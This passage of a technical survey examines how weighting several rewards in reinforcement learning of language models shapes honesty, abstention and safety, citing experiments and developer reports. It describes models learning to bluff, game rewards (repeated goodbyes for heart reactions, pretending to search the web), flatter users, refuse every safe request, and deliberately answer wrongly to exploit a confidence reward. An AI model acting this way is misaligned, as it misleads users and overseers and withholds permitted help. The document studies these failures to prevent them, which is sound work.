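so the group favours honesty if $pr/b$ is greater than 1. For example, a code model in the study had a success rate of 0.735, and $b$ was 0.3. An honest attempt therefore pays better than a bluff only if $r$ is above 0.41. A team that set both rewards to 0.3 because it valued both verdicts equally would be training the model to bluff.

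Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, using GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The tasks were code, abstention on school mathematics, and a logic task in Datalog, a simple rule language. In the logic task, the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. It bluffs if it claims, without a valid proof, that the statement follows, and it makes an honest attempt if it lists everything that does follow. They measured honesty by how often the model gave the honest verdict on test items where that verdict was right, and counted a run as collapsed if this rate ended at 20% or less. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Most runs with a ratio well below 1 did, while several just below 1 recovered.

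### The pull of other prompts

CORRECT is a bluff on a buggy function but the right answer on a correct one. Updates on correct functions make the word CORRECT more likely, and some of this effect carries over to the buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov add a correction for it. To first order, an update makes the model more honest if

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa \qquad\qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_o\,c}{W_t\,b}$$

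Here $W_t$ measures how undecided the model still is on the buggy functions, as the sum of $h(1-h)$ over them, where $h$ is the probability of answering BUGGY. $W_o$ is the same sum over the correct functions, and $c$ is how much more reward the right verdict earns than the wrong one on those functions. The rate $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate weighted toward functions where the model is undecided. The coupling $s$, computed from gradients, compares how far an update on one class of function moves verdicts on the other class with how far an update on the buggy class moves verdicts within that class.

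The coupling was 0.89 and 0.99 for the two code models. A value near 1 means that an update shifts the verdict on all functions almost equally, as if the model were learning how often to say BUGGY rather than when. The ratio needed for honesty to improve from the start is therefore higher, at about 2.1. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct functions, $W_o$ shrinks and the required ratio falls back towards 1.

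The table shows four runs of the 3-billion-parameter code model, one for each ratio. Before training, the model correctly classified 66% of buggy functions and 80% of correct ones.

| Ratio $pr/b$ | Buggy functions recognised, update 10 | Update 40 | Update 100 | Correct functions recognised, update 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 51% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
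| 3 | 87% | 99% | 93% | 45% |

After 40 updates, honesty was at zero in both the 0.95 and 1.25 runs. By the end, it was still at zero in one run and recovering in the other. An honesty curve that hits zero early in training is therefore weak evidence about where the run will end, unless the team also knows the success rate and the rewards.

An ablation supports the explanation for the early dip. When the researchers trained the model at a ratio of 1.25 on buggy functions alone, it recognised 92% of them after ten updates, compared with 26% when the other prompts were included. But after 30 updates it called every correct function buggy. The other prompts had made the model more likely to bluff, but they had also kept it from calling every function buggy.

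The same coupling limits how much a larger honesty reward can help. Above a certain ratio, buggy functions push the model towards answering BUGGY more strongly than correct functions push it away, and it starts to reject good code. Measurements on the starting models put this limit at about 2.15 to 2.2. The share of correct functions that the model recognised barely changed in the run at a ratio of 2, but fell to 45% in the run at 3. A second code model showed the same pattern, with 78% recognised at a ratio of 2 and 52% at 3. A team that monitored only bug detection would still judge the run at 3 to be the best of the four.

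### A checker and a lottery

Bottman and Oblomkov compared two rewards on the Datalog task to find out why some runs below the threshold recover. The checker rewards an honest attempt only if it is valid. The lottery rewards an honest attempt with probability $p$, the starting model's success rate, regardless of validity. At first, the reward for an honest attempt, taken over all prompts, is $r$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise in both cases, so its mean and variance are the same.

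The checker and lottery runs nevertheless ended with very different levels of honesty. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier of two Datalog tasks, all four checker runs first became less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 updates, while all four lottery runs collapsed to 1% or less. In nine matched pairs below the threshold across both tasks, five checker runs survived, two ended in between, and every lottery run collapsed.

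The checker gives the model an incentive to make better attempts. In the four recovering runs, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov checked whether the model had just stopped attempting the hard items. Skipping hard items explained about 1 point of the 12-point gap in validity between its late attempts and the starting model's, and real improvement explained about 11. They call the process a race because the attempts have to improve before bluffs replace them.

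Close to the threshold, the outcome of an individual run depends on chance. The researchers used other runs to fit a model of the race, then forecast three checker and three lottery runs on the harder Datalog task at a ratio of 0.92. The model estimated that each checker run had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 updates and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. No checker run recovered within 160 updates, though they ended 20% to 47% honest, and every lottery run ended less than 1% honest.

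The outcome of these experiments depends mainly on expected reward and the coupling between prompts, and only partly on variance. The variance of the verdict, $h(1-h)$, sets the size of each prompt's contribution, but the difference in expected reward sets its sign. Equalising the spread of two rewards at the start of training would not have distinguished the checker runs from the lottery runs.

### Starting with a generous reward

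A model with a higher success rate can stay honest with a smaller reward for honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest training with a high ratio first and cutting it once the success rate has risen enough to keep $pr/b$ above 1. On the easier Datalog task, they trained for 100 updates at a ratio of 3 and then cut it to 0.95, calculated with the original success rate. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for the next 100 updates. In models trained at 0.95 from the start, honesty had fallen to between 6% and 48% before it recovered.

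On the harder task, the generous phase rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence, so bluffs earned no reward. After the ratio was cut to 0.92, three runs never fell below 67%, whereas models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. All three runs started from the same generously trained model, so they provide little evidence of how reliably the first phase works.

### What a collapsed model still represents

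A model that has stopped giving the honest verdict might also have lost the ability to tell the two cases apart. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the easier Datalog task with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning to detect whether a statement follows from the rules, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

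The probe still ranked a random pair of statements correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But the activations for statements that do not follow had shifted towards the other class, so the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of them at its original cutoff. Training had changed the verdict without removing the information needed for the right one. The probe results do not establish that the model uses this information when it answers, but they suggest that a team facing such a collapse should look at the reward first, since the model has probably not lost the underlying ability.

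### Partial credit for a failed attempt

Developers often give partial credit so that a model can learn before it is able to solve the whole task. A bad attempt can then earn more reward than giving up. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. The model could also give up by writing NONE.

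One reward gave partial credit for correct formatting and for each condition of the statement that the proposed counterexample met. A readable but wrong counterexample earned between 0.10 and 0.35, while giving up earned −0.20. The other reward was outcome-only and gave 1 for refuting the conclusion, −1 for an unreadable response, and 0 for anything else, including giving up or a readable wrong attempt.

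Both versions found valid counterexamples for about 50% of the test statements. They differed in what they did with the rest, and on true theorems, for which no counterexample exists:

| Training | Gave up on false statements | Recognised true theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of counterexamples | 0% | 0% |
| Then partial credit | 2% | 34% |
| Then outcome-only reward | 10% | 65% |

Imitation had removed abstention before reinforcement learning began, and partial credit did little to restore it. The gap in recognising true theorems averaged 33 points over four training runs. When the researchers asked directly whether a theorem was true, the gap shrank to 4 points, with large variation between runs.

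Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit for meeting some of the conditions. But their two rewards also differ in the explicit penalty of 0.30 for giving up, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. A run with partial credit and no such penalty would help separate the two effects. The difference did not show in the success rate, because both rewards trained the task equally well.

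### When normalisation erases a penalty

A small penalty for wrong answers discourages only guesses that are very unlikely to be right. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained models that search Wikipedia before answering. When they rewarded exact matches with the reference answer and gave no penalty, abstention on questions whose evidence they had deleted fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 updates. They also considered a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining on an answerable question and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering has the higher expected reward if the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that threshold is only 9%, so the model should answer almost every question it has some idea about.

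In groups without a correct answer, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, as it did with the smaller length weights. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts abstain and the others are wrong, an abstention gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

whatever the penalty. With two abstentions in a group of eight, this is 1.73 for a penalty of 0.1 or 10.

The distortion can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose two of eight rollouts abstain and each of the other six has a 20% chance of being right. Answering earns 0.12 on average and abstaining earns 0, so training should discourage abstention. An abstention's average advantage is −0.09 without division by the group's standard deviation, but about +0.21 with it. This happens because about a quarter of such groups contain no correct answer. Rewards in those groups differ by only 0.1, but the division scales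 them to the same spread as in any other group.

In the actual training runs with a penalty of 0.1, abstention on answerable questions reached 61% to 79% within 50 updates. Without the division, the penalty could again be used to adjust how often the model abstained. As the penalty rose from 0 to 0.2, abstention on questions with deleted evidence rose from 31% to 45%, and accuracy with the evidence in place fell from 25% to 21%. Even the finished system, which also learned to search better, was not very selective. It abstained on 38% of questions with deleted evidence and 28% of those with intact evidence.

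Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, derive a related result for models that rarely answer. If only one rollout in a group of eight answers, its advantage is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, as if the penalty were 1. That threshold is much too high for a team that chose a penalty of 0.1, and too low for a team that chose 4.5 because it wanted answers only above 82% confidence.

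Because rollouts in a group share a mean and standard deviation, changing the honesty reward can also change the advantages of other rollouts. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward for abstaining to $1 - 2\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the group's answers that are correct, so that abstaining earns more on hard questions and less on easy ones. In the group from the first table, this raises the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.33. The two correct answers still earn 1, but their advantage drops from 1.51 to 1.35. Accuracy was 66.3%, down from 67.1% with the three-valued reward, while a score for appropriate abstention barely rose, from 72.5 to 72.6.

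As a remedy, they leave the rewards unchanged and add $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of each abstention after normalisation, so the advantages of the other rollouts do not change. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this gave better abstention scores than the three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets. With one training run per method, that result is hardly distinguishable from chance, so the support for the remedy comes mostly from the arithmetic.

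### When a model stops answering altogether

An honesty reward can also crowd out correctness. Bottman and Oblomkov found this on school mathematics problems, where the starting model was right 70% of the time when it answered. They estimated that abstaining would earn more reward on average than answering once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded about 2.3. When the penalty was a quarter of this threshold, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of test problems. When it was four times the threshold, the model abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts.

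Che and colleagues explain how training on hard questions can make a model abstain on easy ones. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −4.5, and abstaining earns 0. A model that is right on 60% of its training questions averages −1.2 if it answers everything and 0 if it refuses everything. If it learns a general tendency to abstain faster than it learns which questions it can answer, its average reward rises from −1.2 to 0 as it becomes useless. In their analysis, the reward rises more slowly as it approaches zero, much like an ordinary learning curve levelling off.

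The KL penalty may not prevent this, because its pull towards the model's starting behaviour weakens as answers disappear. If the model answers a question with probability $a$, both the reward gradient and the pull of the penalty contain the factor $a(1-a)$, which approaches zero as $a$ does.

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose reward. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not have caused the results. On 500 easy test questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, which shows that this signal had caused the collapse.

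The collapse is not always permanent. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten updates, but recovered after about 6,000. Both experiments made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so the results may not apply to free-form refusals. The collapse depends on a mix of questions on which answering everything loses reward, which may be why Wei and colleagues did not see it.

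### Rewarding confidence separately

Che and colleagues propose to take the choice to abstain out of training. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is the weight on correctness. The second part is highest on average when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. After training, developers choose a threshold and withhold answers with lower confidence. They can make the model more cautious without training it again.

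This is still a sum of two rewards, and its weights still matter. Without the correctness term, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average if it reports its confidence accurately. It would earn 1 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. The honesty reward alone would train the model to fail on hard questions and report the failure accurately. Che and colleagues show that a correctness weight $\alpha$ above 1 removes this incentive. With $\alpha = 2$, trying to answer correctly earns 1.39 on average, compared with 1 for a deliberately wrong answer.

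In three runs with this weight on the small model, the share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers measured confidence with a linear readout of the model's internal state and did not test whether a model would learn to state its confidence honestly in words.

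## What developers have reported from production training

The companies behind widely used assistants mostly report on larger models than those in the experiments above, but they rarely publish runs in which they remove or reweight a single reward. The failures they explain usually involve several changes to training at once, so few of these accounts show what one reward did. They also often describe the design of a safeguard without reporting a separate test of it.

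### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

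OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May lists several changes combined in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

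The checks before release gave little warning. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. However, none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

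The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked because the test was not a held-out evaluation. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in these tests, and the new reward came from the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will do well on that measure whether or not its answers are better.

### Other explanations for the sycophancy

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no weights, variances or ablations. It is therefore only an inference that the new reward gained influence because it varied more than the primary one.

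Users' liking for agreement could have been enough to cause the shift, even if the feedback reward varied no more than the primary reward. OpenAI says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift. Suppose both rewards have a weighted standard deviation of 1. A score for agreeing with the user, also with a standard deviation of 1, has a correlation of −0.2 with the primary reward and 0.3 with the feedback reward. Without the feedback reward, agreement has a covariance of −0.2 with the total reward, so training makes it less common. Adding the feedback reward raises the covariance to +0.1, so agreement becomes more common. Variance could still have decided the outcome. If the feedback reward's standard deviation were half as large, the covariance would be −0.05 and agreement would slowly decline.

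It is also unclear whether training made the model more sycophantic or just did less to correct it. Each update involves new post-training, the training that follows text prediction, so the April model may have ended up worse than its predecessor because the primary reward removed less of a tendency that was already there. Plotting sycophancy over the course of the run would help show whether resistance to it was reversed or merely swamped.

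In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert interprets the case as the feedback signal overpowering the primary rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to move. This resembles what Liu and colleagues found for response length but differs from the variance explanation. Agreeing with the user may be as easy to learn as changing response length, even from a reward with ordinary variance.

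Some of the behaviour may not have come from the rewards. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI has also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. The rollback undid all the changes together, so it does not show which one mattered. The brief also states that OpenAI weighted user satisfaction more heavily, but OpenAI reported only a new signal and did not give its weight.

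### A user-approval reward at Meta

Meta has published the kind of comparison that is missing for GPT-4o. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, all trained with a weight of 0.7 on the helpfulness reward and 0.3 on the safety reward. A third reward model estimated the probability that a user would react to a response with a heart emoji, and its weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

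| Weight of the heart reward | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts at both weights. Han and colleagues found that the safety and heart rewards were negatively correlated. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, so the heart reward sometimes penalised correct refusals. Filtering such examples out of the reward model's training data helped only slightly, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias, which can work only while the safety reward keeps enough influence.

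The model also learned to exploit the heart reward. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the largest weight on this reward, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, much as Liu and colleagues conditioned the length reward on a correct answer.

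The drop in helpfulness is harder to explain, because helpfulness and the heart reward were positively correlated. Han and colleagues attribute it to the objectives sharing a fixed optimisation budget. If the weights set the shares, helpfulness's share fell from 70% to 64% and then 54% as the heart reward's weight increased. But safety's share also shrank with each increase, and the safety score did not fall further at the larger weight.

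Each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts, and training reinforced the best of four responses according to that model. The researchers did not add the three rewards for the same response, so a high-variance reward dominating a sum cannot be the cause. Multiplying all four scores by ten would not change which response scored highest. The study is good evidence that a reward for user approval can make a model worse on other objectives, at least as reward models score them, but it does not test the mechanism in GRPO.

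### A switch in Llama 2 and a scaled sum in Sparrow

Some developers had built safeguards against such conflicts years earlier. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and then chose between their scores instead of adding them:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. On a tagged prompt, the reward excludes $R_h$, so helpfulness cannot outweigh safety.

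The threshold protects safety less completely on untagged prompts. In Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses with a score below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low. At that rate, 45% of unsafe responses to these prompts would receive their helpfulness score instead. The switch also means that scores from two different models are compared. If an unsafe answer has a safety score of 0.10 and a harmless but useless one has a helpfulness score of 0.05, the unsafe answer gets the higher reward.

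Meta then rescaled the chosen scores to a common mean and spread to improve stability and balance them against the KL penalty. Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this step came too late to correct an imbalance between the objectives.

Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web, learned from a sum. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) gives its reward as

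$$R = \tilde{R}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{R}_{\text{rule}_i} - \text{penalties for length and bad formatting}$$

where $R_{\text{pref}}$ predicts which responses people prefer and $R_{\text{rule}_i}$ is the estimated probability that the response follows rule $i$. The tilde means that the researchers normalised a score with a running mean and standard deviation, because the preference and rule models had different output ranges. This is an early relative of per-reward normalisation, but the statistics come from the whole run, not from one group.

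Averaging over the rules further reduces their influence. The researchers collected ratings for 23 rules. If the reward averages 23 uncorrelated rule scores, the average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{23}$, or 0.21, compared with 1 for the preference score. Breaking a rule that the model violates 1% of the time would lower the reward by about 0.44 points, so a response that people like half a standard deviation more would still get a higher reward. A seriously harmful response may break several rules at once, which would lower its reward more.

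DeepMind's ablations show that the rule reward still had a clear effect. After training on the preference reward alone, people preferred the model's responses much more often, but the model also broke rules more often. Adding either the rule reward or adversarial prompts designed to provoke violations lowered the violation rate. Adding both gave the lowest rate, and people still clearly preferred the resulting model to the untrained baseline. The adversarial prompts may have helped partly because rule scores vary more when violations are common.

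### Fitting the safety weights to the helpfulness reward

OpenAI researchers took a more direct approach to the problem of scale. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fit the safety weights before reinforcement learning begins, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts its weight during training. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ of each of about 20 features of a response, such as whether it contains a short apology or judgemental language. The total reward is

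$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

To find the weights $w_i$, the researchers generate four responses of known rank for each prompt. For a dangerous request, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with disallowed content. They then minimise the average over all pairs of

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

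This loss is zero only if the better response scores at least one point higher with helpfulness included. If the helpfulness model scores disallowed content five points higher than the better response, fitting raises the safety weights until they overcome that lead. The researchers can check the ranking on held-out examples before they train the language model. In one check, the helpfulness model alone did not separate perfect refusals from disallowed content, and adding the rules made ranking errors much rarer.

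Mu and colleagues also tried weights that they set by hand. (The paper's table of results appears to have two headings swapped, so the columns below follow its text.)

| Safety weights | Refusals in the ideal style | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85% | 96% |
| Set by hand | 3% | 96% | 90% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 68% | 99% | 88% |
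| Fitted | 77% | 95% | 94% |

With the smaller hand-set weights, disallowed content fell sharply, but almost none of the refusals had the right style. The size of the rewards may explain this. A perfect refusal earned 1 point, a refusal with minor flaws a third of a point, and disallowed content −1. Suppose the helpfulness model scored both alternatives one point above the perfect refusal. The perfect refusal would still have a higher total reward than disallowed content, because the rules put it 2 points ahead, but a lower total than the flawed refusal, because the rules put it only two thirds of a point ahead. Multiplying the weights by ten widens that second gap to 6.7 points.

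Supervised training on ideal responses had already produced the right style in 56% of refusals. If the hand-weighted run started from that model, as the fitted run did, reinforcement learning nearly eliminated a behaviour that one of its rewards favoured. This is the clearest sign in the developers' reports of an objective being swamped because its weight was too small for the scale of the helpfulness reward.

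Fitting on artificial responses has limits, because the model's own rollouts may differ too little from one another for the rules to affect the update. Refusal style benefited most when the researchers used more safety prompts.

The same project also produced the opposite failure when the team trained a comparison model on safety data from human annotators. The first version refused every safe request in the evaluation while earning a perfect safety score. The annotators' data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of that reward model's training data, so an objective's share of the data can be a poor predictor of its influence.

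### Limiting how long a reward applies

A developer can also limit a reward's influence by using it only briefly. The last stage of reinforcement learning for *DeepSeek-R1* had 1,700 updates, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The general prompts included the safety prompts, so the harmlessness reward was also used only in those 400 updates.

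DeepSeek illustrates reward hacking with a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The results would look the same if the helpfulness reward were sound but had crowded out coding. Human ratings of the responses could help distinguish these explanations, since they should improve if the reward is sound but not if the model is gaming it.

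DeepSeek ran an ablation of its language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, responses increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, consistency held steady, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores dropped slightly. The reward therefore had an effect even though consistency barely changed while it was in place. A flat reward curve can mean that the reward is keeping a behaviour steady against pressure from the other rewards.

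### Behaviours that OpenAI traced to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then compared training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher.

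This comparison links a specific trait to a specific reward, which the GPT-4o account does not do. It is not an ablation, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data in the same fix. Nothing suggests that the goblin mentions displaced another objective, so this is not a case of swamping. The case does show a weakness in designs that give each reward its own prompts. The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt asked for that personality, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses to other prompts.

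OpenAI has also traced a form of deception in GPT-5.1 to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, according to a company passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader. The model used its browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched the web, which made up most of its deceptive behaviour at deployment. OpenAI attributes this behaviour to a reward that favoured it, not to an honesty reward that had lost its influence.

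## Learning curves and reward statistics for each objective

The easiest way to track each reward is to log it separately, because the training program must compute every reward before adding them up.

### What to log

Five figures per objective are enough for a first diagnosis:

- the mean reward over the batch, before multiplying by the assigned weight
- the standard deviation of the reward within each group, averaged over groups
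- the share of groups in which the reward does not vary
- the reward's correlation with the final advantage, computed within each group and then averaged
- the score on a held-out evaluation, repeated at intervals during the run

The mean is easiest to read as a position on the reward's scale. Wang and colleagues call this the saturation ratio:

$$s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}$$

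where $\bar r_k$ is the batch mean of reward $k$, and the other two terms are the lowest and highest possible values. They caution that room left on the scale is not always room for improvement. For example, if a faulty scorer marks 10% of safe responses as harmful, even a perfectly safe model will average only 0.9.

The standard deviation matters because it determines how hard a reward can push. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when the only reward is 0 or 1, the GRPO update from one group is

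$$g = \sigma\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-) \qquad\qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $k$ of the $G$ rollouts earn the reward, $\bar g_+$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over those rollouts, $\bar g_-$ is the average over the rest, and $\sigma$ is the reward's standard deviation within the group. The standard deviation over the whole batch can be misleading. If every rollout earns 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, the batch standard deviation is 0.5, but the reward contributes nothing to the update.

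*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends logging the share of groups without reward variation from the first update, because learning can stop while the dashboard still looks fine. With several rewards, logging this share only for the total is not enough. If all the rollouts in a group are harmful but some are more helpful than others, the total varies and the harmlessness reward does not. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a closely related figure that a team can compute for each objective, the share of prompts on which a given reward varies within the group.

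A high share of groups without variation is common even in ordinary training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a mathematics run with groups of eight in which 59% of training steps produced such groups, rising from 54% early to 62% late. The rollouts in these groups can all pass or all fail, so it helps to count the two cases separately. In a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Bay and Yearick analysed, a language model solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none.

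The correlation with the advantage should compare only responses to the same prompt, as training does. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) tested a published method for removing reward models' preference for long answers. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled, but increased it from 0.10 to 0.12 among responses to the same prompt.

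This correlation is also noisy. For two unrelated quantities, its random error is about 0.38 in a group of eight rollouts and about 0.05 when averaged over 64 groups. A value of 0.03 in one batch is therefore indistinguishable from zero, so a team needs to average over many updates.

### Reading the figures together

None of these figures identifies a swamped objective by itself, but the combination often does.

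| Condition | Mean reward | Spread within groups | Groups without variation | Correlation with the advantage | Held-out evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swamped | Flat, well below the maximum | Clear | Few | Near zero | Poor, not improving |
| Saturated | Flat, near the maximum | Small | Most, with every rollout passing | Unreliable, because few groups vary | Good |
| Reversed | Falling | Clear at first | Few at first, then more with every rollout failing | Negative | Getting worse |
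| Gamed | Rising | Clear, then shrinking | More and more, with every rollout passing | Positive | Flat or getting worse |
| None of the four: reward never earned | Flat, near the minimum | Almost none | Most, with every rollout failing | Unreliable, because few groups vary | Poor |

A safety objective is swamped when its reward distinguishes good rollouts from bad ones but other rewards determine which ones the update favours. A near-zero correlation with the total reward can indicate this, but it can also occur when a strong effect from the harmlessness reward exactly cancels an opposite effect from helpfulness. To tell the two apart, a team can divide the reward's weighted standard deviation by the standard deviation of the total. A small ratio means the reward is swamped, while a large one suggests it is keeping the objective's score steady, as DeepSeek's language-consistency reward seems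 to have done. If the mean reward is flat but the correlation is clearly positive, the objective has influence, and the likelier problems are a noisy scorer or a behaviour that is hard to learn.

**Saturated.** The held-out evaluation matters most in this row, because the training prompts may simply be too easy.

When an objective is **reversed**, the correlation usually turns negative before the mean has visibly dropped, since each update moves the mean only slightly. Late in the run, when nearly all rollouts fail, the figures look like those of a reward the model never earned, and a team can tell the two cases apart only if it has logged the run from the start.

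When an objective is gamed, all four training statistics look like those of a successful run. Only the held-out evaluation can reveal the problem, and only if it uses a different scorer. A second reward model trained on the same preference data may well share the first one's flaw.

If no rollouts earn the reward, raising its weight won't help until some do, as with the rarely earned format and abstention rewards in earlier experiments.

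Each kind of prompt should have its own averages. If 5% of prompts are dangerous and the model gives harmful responses to half of them, mean harmlessness over the whole batch is still 0.975.

### When violations are rare

Suppose 1% of rollouts break a safety rule, at the same rate on every prompt. The harmlessness reward is 1 for a rollout that follows the rule and 0 for one that breaks it. Bay and Yearick give the probability that all $G$ rollouts in a group receive the same reward:

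$$P(\text{no variation}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the probability that a rollout earns the reward. With $p = 0.99$ and groups of eight, this is $0.99^8 + 0.01^8$, or about 92%, the same share as for the rare abstentions discussed earlier. Larger groups help slowly, with 85% still carrying no safety signal at sixteen rollouts and 53% at 64.

The log for this objective would show a mean of 0.99, an average within-group standard deviation of 0.03 and no variation in 92% of groups. All three figures match the saturated row. But if the rule matters, the objective may still need improvement, because an assistant that answers ten million such prompts a day would break the rule on 100,000 of them.

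The objective may also be swamped in the remaining 8% of groups. Typically, one rollout in such a group breaks the rule, which gives harmlessness a standard deviation of 0.33. If both rewards have a weight of 1 and are uncorrelated, the correlation between harmlessness and the advantage is 0.31 when helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.07 when it has a standard deviation of 5. Violations strongly affect the update in the first case and barely affect it in the second, although the other harmlessness statistics are identical in both cases.

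A batch of 64 prompts contains only about five groups with a violation, so the correlation has a random error of about 0.17, which is too large to separate 0.31 from 0.07 reliably. If testers collect prompts on which the model breaks the rule 30% of the time, only about 6% of groups lack variation. The two correlations become roughly 0.42 and 0.09, with an error of about 0.05, so one batch is enough to tell them apart. The team can score these rollouts and compute their advantages without using them to update the model.

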